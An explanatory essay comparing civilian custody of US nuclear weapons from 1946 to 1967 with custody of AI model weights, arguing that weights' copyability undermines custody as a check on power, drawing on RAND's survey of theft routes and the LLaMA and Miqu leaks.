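# Copyable model weights and the limits of custody as a check on power

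## Custody as a check on power, and what model weights are

Custody is physical or technical possession of a thing, as distinct from the authority to order its use. Under divided custody, one party holds a weapon and another may order its use, so each can block the other. The United States divided custody of its nuclear weapons for about twenty years after the Second World War, though the division steadily weakened. A similar check could in principle apply to an advanced AI model, because nobody can run the model without its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Unlike a bomb, however, the weights are a computer file, which can be copied.

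### United States nuclear weapons, 1946 to 1967

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave the development, manufacture and custody of atomic weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a board of five civilians, while the armed forces kept the bombers. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the AEC took over the stockpile in the last weeks of 1946. In April 1947 President Truman learned that the country had only about 13 weapons, none of them assembled. In May 1948 the committee through which the services dealt with the AEC listed the duties of custody. They included accounting for weapons and components, guarding, inspecting and repairing them, and making them available for training and scientific study, but the committee did not list authority to use them.

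The armed services made their strongest bid for custody on 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when American bombers had gone to Europe but the bombs were still at home. Defense Secretary James Forrestal told Truman that split control risked confusion and failure to act in a surprise attack, and that crews had to handle a weapon regularly to use it well (Wellerstein 2025, *The Most Awful Responsibility*). The AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, replied that broad policy should decide the matter, and that the law already let a president transfer weapons in an emergency, according to notes he dictated straight after the meeting (National Security Archive, *Meeting with the President*, 1948). In another account of the meeting, also at the National Security Archive, Truman said that responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it. Two days later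 he turned Forrestal down.

Wellerstein points out that custody and authorisation were separate issues, but that in practice the military had no access to the bombs while it lacked custody. The AEC's custody therefore restrained the armed forces but not the president, who could order the AEC to deliver weapons whenever he judged it necessary. Truman had already decided to approve the first transfer of nuclear components to the military when he invited the AEC chairman, Gordon Dean, to the White House in April 1951 to discuss it.

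The check weakened in stages, according to the Department of Defense history. In 1950 Truman let the services store bomb assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the AEC kept the nuclear cores in the United States, ready to fly out on his order. The first cores went to Guam in 1951. In 1955 President Eisenhower left weapons above 600 kilotons in AEC custody even at military bases, and under the rules that followed nobody could insert a core into one of these bombs without the approval and presence of an AEC custodian. Civilian custodians proved awkward on warships, so from 1956 the AEC designated ship and base commanders as its custodians, which meant that the officer guarding a weapon for the AEC also commanded the unit that would use it. In the same year Eisenhower approved the automatic transfer of every finished weapon in a defence emergency, which a military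 commander could declare.

Even before that, AEC custody was weaker than the law suggests. At one storage site around 1950, the AEC had eleven people and the military about 500, and at least one AEC commissioner thought its custody "an empty concept". According to a 1961 chronology of the AEC's position, attached to Belk's *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, the AEC stopped making any concerted effort to defend civilian control in the spring of 1956. By the time of that memorandum, the AEC held less than 10 percent of the stockpile. In 1966 the AEC itself proposed giving up the rest, which would save 36 posts and $293,000 a year. President Johnson agreed in February 1967, and the two sides signed the final agreement in March. Missiles in silos and submarines had cut the time for a decision from hours to minutes, and few people still thought there was time to involve a separate custodian.

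By then, coded locks had taken over part of the work of custody. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy committed the government to fitting permissive action links to all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon inoperable until someone enters a preset number. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had been so worried about weapons in allied hands that they halted further dispersals until plans for the locks were under way.

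Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things that a lock on a nuclear weapon might do, in order of difficulty: stop one deranged person, meet the legal requirements of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and make a seized weapon useless. He thought the available equipment was good enough for the first and would be a real deterrent in the third. The fourth needed a weapon that would destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock. Any level of command could hold the combination, he noted, down to the American officer standing next to the weapon, but if that officer held it, control would be the same as before the lock was fitted.

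Once weapons had locks, the power to refuse moved from whoever guarded the weapon to whoever knew the code. People can copy a code as easily as any other information, but it is useless without the weapon it unlocks, and that weapon is still in only one place.

### What made physical custody a check

Five properties of a physical weapon give its custodian some power. The custodian can refuse to release it, and no longer has it after handing it over. The custodian can also count the stock, notice a loss, and search for and recover a missing weapon.

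Refusal is the simplest of these. Under the 1955 rules, if an AEC custodian withheld approval, a bomber crew had a bomb casing but no nuclear core. Because the custodian held the core, refusal physically obstructed the crew, whereas a written rule alone would have depended on their obedience.

Each weapon that the military gained through a transfer was also one that the AEC gave up. Dean described the 1951 transfer as the end of the AEC's "civilian responsibility" over part of the war reserve, and he was literally right, because those cores were now on Guam with the Air Force. By 1959 the military had about 82 percent of the stockpile, and anyone with access to the figures could see that little of the old balance remained.

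Counting cores made precise limits possible. When Eisenhower released more cores in 1953, he required that the number of cores at each site never exceed the number of bomb assemblies there. An inspector could check this by walking through the storeroom with a list.

A loss is noticed only if somebody checks. In August 2007 an Air Force crew flew six cruise missiles from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana without knowing that they carried nuclear warheads. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the error to a change of plan that never reached the daily work documents. The crew that opened the storage facility did not check the missiles properly, and three further groups skipped their own checks. The Air Force had once required a signature and a check of serial numbers each time bomber weapons changed hands, but it had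 dropped the practice. Nobody missed the warheads for more than 36 hours, until a crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found them. Because the warheads were physical objects, moving them to one base left them missing from the other, and a single competent inspection at either end was enough to reveal the error.

Recovery can be slow and still succeed. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain and dropped four hydrogen bombs. Searchers found three on land. The fourth fell into the Mediterranean, where a fisherman saw it come down under a parachute. According to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *The story of “Little Alvin” and the lost H-bomb*, the submersible Alvin made 34 dives, located the bomb, lost it when a lifting hook bent, and located it again. The Navy raised it after 80 days on the seabed. A Soviet ship had been lurking nearby,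 and American officials feared it might reach the bomb first. That worry ended once the Navy had the bomb on deck, because there was no second copy to look for.

These properties have in common what economists call rivalry. A thing is rivalrous if one party's possession or use of it denies it to another. A bicycle is rivalrous because its owner can't ride it while it is lent out, but a recipe is not, since the person who passes it on can still cook the dish.

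### What model weights are

A modern AI model is a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights are the numbers that the calculation multiplies by and adds. The American research organisation RAND (2024) describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. RAND said the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, took terabytes to store, and it expected their size to grow substantially.

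Suppose a model has one trillion weights, each stored in one byte (eight bits). The whole file is then one terabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. That is a lot to send over a network, but it fits on a portable drive the size of a wallet.

Nobody writes these numbers by hand. Training begins with random weights and a great deal of text, cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the training program computes an error, *L*, which is large when the model gave the token that really came next a low probability. For each weight *w* the program then works out how *L* would change if *w* moved slightly, and replaces *w* with

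*w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* is a small step size. Each step nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. After enough steps, over trillions of tokens, the model predicts text well. Further training, on worked examples and graded attempts at tasks, changes the same numbers again and makes the model useful as an assistant or an agent.

The product of all that spending is stored in one file. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. The estimated cost of running a model was less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so the money spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Anyone who obtains the weights therefore avoids nearly everything that made them hard to produce. According to RAND, they would then need only computing power to run the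 model and its architecture (the layout of the calculation), which they might be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

Running a model requires physical hardware. A stored file of weights does nothing until an operator loads it into the memory of specialised chips, which can only multiply by numbers they can reach. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, the example model needs at least five chips, and somewhat more in practice because they must also hold the conversation in progress. An operator who serves many users at once loads the weights into many such groups of chips. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts this dependence on scarce hardware as one of the few helpful similarities between AI and nuclear weapons, since a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and an advanced model needs advanced chips for both training and use.

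### Three powers over a model

In the American nuclear case, the AEC held the cores, the military services provided the aircraft, and the president could order an attack. Power over a frontier model could be divided in the same way.

One power is holding the weights, which the company that trained the model usually does at first. Another is providing the machines. Google has its own data centres, while many other developers rent chips from cloud companies, so the hardware's owner may have had no part in making the model. The third power is deciding which tasks the model will do, for whom and within what limits. A company's leadership has this power, and so might a government that has contracted for the model or taken control of it. It does not require possession of the weights. Ordinary customers already send requests through an online interface and get answers without receiving the file.

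One organisation can hold the weights, provide the machines and give the orders, in which case custody checks nobody outside it. Proposals for a check start by separating these powers. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, as saying that the United States and its competitors need to find "the permissive action link for AI". Such a lock would have to work under conditions that the AEC never faced. The AEC could leave a core in its vault until an emergency, but a model in daily service has its weights loaded into somebody's machines all the time, and a file, unlike a core, can be copied without the original going missing. This raises the question of whether a party that only holds the weights can still stop those who provide the machines or those who give the orders.

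## How copying breaks a divided-custody check

A party that only holds a model's weights has far less power over the model than the AEC had over a bomb, for two reasons. First, copying weakens each of the five properties that made physical custody useful. Second, a model runs only when its weights are on the operator's machines, so in ordinary service the custodian must supply what a nuclear custodian could withhold.

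### What copying does to the five properties

A custodian's refusal works when the person refused has no other source. An Air Force commander whom the AEC turned down in 1949 could not get cores anywhere else. An escaped copy of a model's weights (a usable copy outside the control of its intended holders) is another source, so anyone with access to it can ignore the custodian's refusal. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capabilities, lists what a company can do about a model on its own servers: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, investigate abuse, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. The company can do none of this to a downloaded copy. The new holder can retrain the copy, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on, and the company may never find out.

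Unlike a custodian who hands over a core, someone who passes on a copy of the weights still has the original, so there is nothing missing to explain. Copying even terabytes of weights would be trivial for a person with unthrottled access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Weights also can't be lent the way cores were. When a bomber squadron returned a core after an exercise, the AEC had the same control over it as before, but a custodian who gets a file back learns only that the borrower once had it, and the borrower may have kept a copy.

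Counting copies fails because a model in normal use is loaded on many groups of chips at once, and the number of copies isn't fixed. Training also creates copies, and Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that developers keep many instances of the weights on different hardware and save numerous intermediate versions. If a treaty allowed ten copies of a model, an inspector who found ten would still not know whether there was an eleventh on a drive in somebody's desk.

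The warheads that left Minot were missing from their bunker, but a file stays in place when someone copies it. The custodian can compare every bit of the original with a reference version and learn only that the original is still there. Any trace of the copying would be in network traffic or access records, and a custodian who was not watching at the time may have no trace at all. Barnett adds that even close surveillance of a developer could begin too late, because somebody might already have taken the weights.

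Copying also makes it hard to confirm that stolen weights have been recovered. Raising the bomb at Palomares ended the search, but police who seize a drive of stolen weights have one copy and cannot tell how many others exist. Barnett thinks authorities might still stop the spread if only a small group had received the weights, but that it would be extremely difficult to confirm that nobody in the group had copied them further.

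The AEC's custody was meant to give it the power to refuse, and the other four properties let everyone see how much of that power remained. A custodian of model weights can lose the power to refuse without knowing it, because someone can copy the weights and leave the guarded original intact.

### Running a model means having it

Even if nobody stole anything, divided custody of weights would face a difficulty that divided custody of bombs did not.

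1. A model runs only when its weights are in the memory of the chips that do the calculation.
2. Whoever controls those chips can normally read that memory.
3. Whoever can read a file can copy it.
4. A party that runs the model can therefore have its own copy from the first day.
5. A custodian who later refuses to release the weights denies that party nothing.

A bomber crew needed a core only to carry out a nuclear strike, so the AEC could wait for an order before deciding whether to release one. A custodian of weights has to decide before routine service starts, and that decision covers every later use, because the same file that answers customers' letters could also be used to break into a rival's network. Klyman and Piliero observe that nuclear fuel has a hard line between peaceful and military use, since a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade. AI has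 no such line, they note, because no separate capability or mode distinguishes a harmful system from a peaceful one. A custodian therefore can't release only the harmless part of a model.

One answer is for the custodian to run the machines itself and let other parties send requests, as AI companies already do with their customers. The custodian can then cut off anyone it likes. But it holds both the weights and the means of using them, so the arrangement does not check the custodian's own power.

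An operator separate from the holder can copy the weights, while a holder who is also the operator needs no one's consent to use them. For divided custody to work as a check, something must therefore stop the operator from taking a copy. Secure enclaves, which are hardware-isolated areas of a processor, are meant to prevent whoever controls the chips from reading their memory. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), even the most advanced enclaves depend on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromises any one can expose the weights. Caps on outbound data leave the memory readable but are meant to stop a copy from leaving the building.

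Even if the weights are copied, the owner of the chips keeps some power to refuse, because one party's use of a chip limits what is left for others. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of how countries might cope with losing access to foreign models, calls possession of weights necessary but not sufficient, and notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for running its Kimi K3 model. However, an operator that owns its chips already has both the weights and the hardware to run them.

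### The arithmetic of defection

A simple model shows how much hangs on whether parties must act together. Suppose that *n* parties share control of something dangerous, and that in any year each has a probability *p* of defecting, meaning that it becomes willing to misuse the thing against the others' wishes. If misuse needs all of them, the yearly risk is

*p*<sup>*n*</sup>

If each can take a copy and use it alone, the yearly risk is the chance that at least one defects:

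1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose each of three parties independently has a 2% chance of defecting each year. If all three must agree, the annual risk is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million. If any one can act alone, it is 1 − 0.98<sup>3</sup>, or 5.9%, about 7,000 times as high. Over five years, the three parties then have fifteen chances to defect, so the risk of at least one defection is 1 − 0.98<sup>15</sup>, or 26%, and it passes 50% in the twelfth year.

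A government can make misuse of a bomb less likely by requiring more parties to consent to its use, but giving more parties their own readable copy of a model's weights makes an escape more likely. With ten parties, the chance that all defect in the same year is about 1 in 10<sup>17</sup>, while the chance that at least one does is 18%.

The 2% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is mildly reassuring, but less so than the same record would be for bombs, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the theft is harder to notice. If the true rate were a tenth as high, the risk from copying would be 0.6% a year and 3% over five years, which is a lower absolute risk but a larger ratio between the two cases.

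The model also assumes that the parties defect independently, that the rate is constant, that a party's willingness to defect lasts only for the year it arises, and that nobody recovers what a defector has taken. The table shows the five-year risk when some of these assumptions fail.

| Assumption | All three must agree | Any one can act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Independent parties, 2% each every year | 0.004% | 26% |
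| A party that becomes willing stays willing | 0.09% | 26% |
| A single crisis year with 10% each, no risk in the other four | 0.1% | 27% |
| Half of each party's 2% comes from a cause that affects all three at once | 4.9% | 18% |

The risk of 8 in a million under unanimous control depends heavily on the three parties being independent, and no real institution is likely to achieve a risk that low. The parties may well share a weakness. For example, a government could order all of them to cooperate, or a wartime emergency could persuade them all in the same week. A shared cause of that size raises the risk more than a thousandfold. Under the same corrections, the 26% risk from copying stays between 18% and 27%, so the case against copyable weights rests on that risk rather than on the 8 in a million.

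If any of the three parties could steal a physical object alone, but searchers recovered it half the time before the thief could use it, each party's effective rate would fall to 1% a year and the five-year risk to 14%. It isn't safe to assume the same reduction for a stolen file, because the searchers can't tell whether they have found the last copy.

The calculation probably understates the risk for copyable weights, because it gives each party the same 2% chance whether it must seize an object or duplicate a file. Seizing a bomb is an open act of mutiny that most officers would refuse to join, but copying a file can be quiet and deniable, and the person doing it may intend only to keep a backup.

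### Two copyable dangers: stolen exploits and smallpox

States have guarded other dangerous things that people can duplicate, and their record gives some test of the argument.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of the tools, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, reportedly after the NSA had warned it, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread from machine to machine, encrypting files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The United States later blamed North Korea. In June another program, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue and did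 far more expensive damage. Western governments attributed it to the Russian military.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft of the NSA's hacking tools, including EternalBlue, to the American military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen. The comparison conveys how serious the theft was, but stolen missiles would have left the military with fewer, and two hostile states could not both have fired the same one. The NSA still had EternalBlue after the theft, and anyone else could get it too. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

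The affair also suggests that using a hacking tool can give others a copy of it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that hackers widely linked to China had used variants of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the hackers might have rebuilt the tools from network traffic captured during an NSA attack. If so, they got the tools without breaking into the NSA's systems.

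In one respect, the NSA's loss of EternalBlue was easier to contain than a leak of model weights would be, because Microsoft's update protected every computer that installed it against the exploit. Most of WannaCry's victims had not installed the update. A developer has no comparable update that would disable a leaked model, though there may be defences against particular harms.

Smallpox is a more encouraging example. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or gave them up, until only two official collections remained, one in the United States and one in what is now Russia. Like model weights, the virus can be copied, because a laboratory worker could take a trace from a vial without visibly depleting it and grow more. Yet the last known outbreak was in 1978, when the virus infected two people in Birmingham,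 England, where a university laboratory had been working with it.

But the count was wrong. For three decades the official number of sites had been two, one of them run by the United States. In July 2014, staff clearing a cold-storage room at a government laboratory on a federal research campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s. Two still contained live virus. No one had missed the vials, and inspecting the official collections could not have revealed them.

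Custody of the vials is also no longer the only barrier. Scientists published the smallpox genome in the 1990s. In 2016 a team at the University of Alberta made infectious horsepox, a related virus, without a sample of it, using DNA fragments ordered to match a published sequence. The WHO forbids other laboratories to hold more than a fifth of the smallpox genome. Many DNA manufacturers also screen their orders, so part of the job of guarding smallpox now falls to companies that have never held the virus.

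Both cases support the claim that custodians of copyable things can't count them reliably or notice every loss. Smallpox weighs against the stronger claim that anything copyable must soon escape and cause harm, but its custodians had an easier job because almost nobody wants smallpox, nobody earns money by using it, and a collection can stay frozen for years. The NSA's tools were more like weights because they were valuable, in regular use, and held by many operators. Signing keys, which companies use to vouch for their software, are also copyable, and some organisations have kept theirs secret for decades. However, a key can stay inside one small device while in use.

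### Did nuclear secrecy face the same problem?

Like model weights, information about nuclear weapons could be copied, and spies copied it. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed it closely. Los Alamos still had its drawings, so nothing was missing from its files to reveal the theft, just as nothing would be missing if someone copied a model's weights.

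But the Soviet Union then needed four years, a reactor and a plant for separating plutonium before it could test a bomb. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of chips as a tool of regulation, notes that a bomb design is easy to transfer and can be used by many people at once, but that historically a design has often not been enough to produce a weapon. It finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights, because a person with moderate expertise who obtains them can skip the enormous computation that training required.

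The same study compares training a model to enriching uranium. Each is the slow, expensive stage of building the model or the bomb, but training produces a file, which can be copied, unlike enriched uranium. A spy who took a bomb design still had to enrich the uranium, whereas someone who copies weights gets the finished product of training. The objection still partly holds, because the copier needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. Barnett puts the figures at 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training a frontier model and a cluster of only a few for running it.

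Custody did not physically guarantee control of nuclear weapons either, since bombs could also be stolen. At the storage site where eleven AEC staff worked beside about 500 military personnel, the military could have taken the weapons by force at any time. But the staff's presence would have made a seizure obvious. Soldiers would have had to overpower civilian officials, Washington would have known within hours, and the president could have ordered other forces to respond. The soldiers would also have gained a fixed number of weapons, each usable only once. Someone who quietly copies model weights can use them as often as the available chips allow and give them to others, and the copying may never be discovered, in which case nobody would know to respond.

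The objection does affect the arithmetic, because the figure of 8 in a million applies only where no single party can use the object alone. An AEC custodian who stole a core still lacked a casing and an aircraft. Where one party can steal a complete weapon, the risk starts much closer to the 26%, and the advantage of a physical object is that its theft can be detected and the object recovered.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

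Writers on AI policy have argued for years about whether nuclear history is a useful guide, and the ease of copying is one of the main points of dispute. Klyman and Piliero argue that the differences outweigh the similarities. They say it is relatively easy to notice reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists moving across a border, while very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* focuses on excludability, or how far someone can restrict access to a thing. Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce and excludable, but in this view AI has no equivalent input, because people can share technical knowledge and trained models indefinitely, and even chips reach China through smugglers.

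Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes two experts in *Foreign Affairs* who find "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to the public release of a powerful general-purpose capability. But Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is helpful on one point. American presidents have sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and the heads of a few AI companies also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. Both arrangements place enormous responsibility on individuals, which is a reason to want a check on their power but not evidence that custody would provide one.

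On the other side, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose treating advanced chips like enriched uranium, with licences, inventories and inspections, but do not extend this to weights. They write that whoever possesses weights can use and modify them without the developer's oversight, and that a public release is irreversible. They think it is feasible to keep weights from terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but implausible to secure them against a rival superpower. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, also defends learning from nuclear experience, specifically the long history of verifying arms agreements. In a podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons.

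Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Critics of the comparison list many differences, including that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private firms play the leading role, and that there is no agreement about the risks. Hatz accepts these differences but still defends the comparison, partly because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. By that standard, studying the AEC is worthwhile even if nobody could reproduce its custody with weights.

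Much of the disagreement comes from matching different parts of AI to different parts of nuclear technology. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium, while NPSGlobal's *The Blind Spot in AI Governance* calls model weights the "fissile core" of AI. For custody, the important difference is that chips are physical and rivalrous, so an inspector can count them, although smuggling makes this harder. Weights may be as dangerous as a bomb core, but they lack these properties, which allowed the AEC to guard a core.

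The ease of copying weights creates problems for proposals to apply nuclear-style controls to AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes chips that would execute instructions only after several parties had signed them, on the model of permissive action links, and calls the analogy useful functionally and institutionally, not literally. Because the lock is on the chip, it would not stop a copy of the weights from running on hardware without one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a joint international project train a model and could then send the weights to licensed organisations in member countries, as an enrichment plant sends fuel to power stations. The plan includes monitoring licensees to prevent copying, just as international inspectors monitor power stations for diverted fuel. Inspectors can detect diverted fuel by measuring how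 much is missing, but a licensee that copies the weights still has the complete original file, so there is no shortfall to measure.

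## Where copies of weights exist and how weights have been lost

An inspector needs a list of the legitimate copies of a model's weights to recognise a stray one. The AEC's list had one entry for each nuclear core, but a developer's list starts growing on the first day of training and soon includes copies on machines owned by several companies.

### The legitimate copies of one model

RAND names five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research on the trained model, the company's internal use, the public service customers reach over the internet, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises. A widely used model may be in all five at once.

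The example model's trillion weights fill one terabyte. During training, thousands of chips hold the weights in memory. A hardware fault could wipe out weeks of work, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a file from which training can resume. If training lasts 90 days and the developer keeps one checkpoint a day, the developer ends up with 90 files and will want backups in another building. A checkpoint from the first week is a poor model, but one from the last week is nearly as good as the finished product. Some thieves might prefer the late checkpoint because it has not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

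Researchers then make their own copies to train the model further on narrower tasks, test it for dangerous abilities and study its internal workings. An experiment that changes the weights can produce another complete file. Engineers often quantise the model, rounding each weight to fewer bits, to make a smaller version for customers.

Deploying a model creates more copies of its weights. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, are available through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as well as directly from Anthropic. Each cloud needs a file of the weights stored near its chips, and every group of chips loads its own copy from that file. Some partners also run a model on their own machines, as a government might on a closed network.

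The table gives an illustrative count for the example model after training, assuming that 40,000 chips in groups of eight serve customers.

| Where the copies are | Number | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|
| Daily checkpoints from training | 90 | The developer's, or rented |
| Backups of the checkpoints | 90 | A second site |
| Research versions | 50 | The developer's, or rented |
| Stored files for serving customers, at ten sites in each of three clouds | 30 | Cloud companies' |
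| Memory of the chips that serve customers | 5,000 | Cloud companies' |
| Partners that run the model themselves | 5 | Partners' |

The copies in memory disappear when the machines switch off, and their number rises and falls with demand. The other 265 are files that remain until somebody deletes them. A forgotten research version is like the smallpox vials in the Bethesda cold room, and RAND's list of routes to theft includes an additional, less secure copy of the data. RAND advises developers to bring all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, which it treats as a prerequisite for many other protections. It also points out that most people who use the weights never need to read the whole file, so a developer can give them a software interface that makes copying harder.

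A thief who reaches any one of these files needs little time to copy it. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second with nothing to slow it down, the example model takes

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>10</sup> bits per second = 800 seconds

or a little over 13 minutes. At one gigabit a second it takes about two and a quarter hours. Rounding each weight to four bits halves both times, usually at some cost in quality. RAND regarded the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders, because large transfers are easier to spot and block, and developers can cap outbound data to make the transfer far slower. Without a cap, though, a guard has 13 minutes to notice. The Air Force took more than 36 hours to miss six nuclear warheads.

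### RAND's survey of routes to theft

In 2024 RAND published a list of 38 ways someone might steal model weights. The list drew on published cases and on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. RAND included a method if it found evidence that attackers had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported real cases that were not public. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods, though mostly against targets other than AI companies.

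| Category | Routes | In general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting flaws in software |
| Existing credentials | 4 | Obtaining or misusing passwords and other proofs of identity |
| The access control system | 4 | Attacking the system that decides who gets in |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a misconfigured system, a weaker entrance or a less secure copy |
| Specific to AI | 5 | Exploiting machine-learning software, or imitating a model from its answers |
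| Hard-to-reach data and networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, or reaching machines kept off the network |
| Physical access | 7 | Entering buildings or tampering with devices, up to armed break-in and military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through suppliers of equipment, code or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing, extorting or planting staff, or obtaining access that the organisation approves |

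The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states on their highest-priority operations. Eight routes were probably infeasible for everyone below the level of a leading state-backed group but feasible above it. A developer can therefore be well protected against criminals but defenceless against some state attacks. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about spies, physical intrusion and suppliers. They broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

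These scores do not give the probability that a developer will lose its weights. They are for a target with the security of an average technology company, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. They also date from 2024, before AI agents could do much of an intruder's work.

Military takeover is the listed threat that poses the greatest problem for custody as a check on power. In most of its analysis of states, RAND assumes a foreign government that wants to copy weights secretly. It adds that a company will find its weights significantly harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. If custody is meant to restrain the custodian's own government, that government may not need to take the weights secretly.

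### How secure are the laboratories?

RAND also defined five security levels, one for each class of attacker. A system at Security Level 2 can probably stop most opportunistic professionals, but it is not designed to stop insiders. Level 3 extends this to criminal syndicates and insiders, and Level 4 to most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND did not grade individual companies, but it warned that adequate security would take well more investment than they were on course to make.

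Later assessments have been mostly informal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee with a grievance over security, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the leading laboratories were nowhere near able to keep their secrets from a determined state. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) put its fictional leading developer at about Level 2 in early 2026, still working towards Level 3. Both are judgements by people who know the industry, not audits.

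*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes more than 100 security controls that the company put in place for its newest model at the time, including caps on outbound data. These controls are a substantial improvement on ordinary corporate security, but Anthropic said they were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers and were not built for the attackers at the top of RAND's scale.

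### LLaMA and Miqu

Neither of the two best-known losses of weights involved a break-in. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, as Vincent (2023) reported in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. The link was to a torrent, which lets everyone who downloads a file pass pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. All four sizes of the model totaled about 220 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about three minutes.

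Meta learned of the leak when the public did. It defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process. The leaker was presumably an approved applicant or someone who got the files from one, but Meta has never publicly named anyone. By the time it sent copyright notices to websites that helped people download the files, programmers were running the smallest version on their laptops.

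The second leak came from a customer. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral sold only as an online service. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. According to Franzen (2024), in *Mistral CEO confirms 'leak' of new open source AI model*, Mensch blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The leaked files were a quantised copy of an older model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, and did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files.

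RAND believes that at least one of these leaks, and perhaps both, put a model then among the world's best permanently beyond its developer's control. Neither developer had treated its model as a dangerous secret, so the leaks are weak evidence about how well a company guards a model it wants to keep to itself. They are better evidence about the risk of sharing weights with partners, because Meta and Mistral each gave the files to people outside the company, and secrecy then depended on the least careful recipient. The closest match on RAND's list is access that the organisation itself approves.

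Meta and Mistral found out about their leaks because the leakers published the files. If the leakers had kept them or sold them to a single buyer, the companies might still not know about the leaks.

### Fireworks AI

The International AI Safety Report found that there had been no confirmed public theft of weights by December 2025. This is consistent with these two leaks only if a leak by an authorised recipient does not count as theft. The Fireworks AI case, ten months later, involved intruders.

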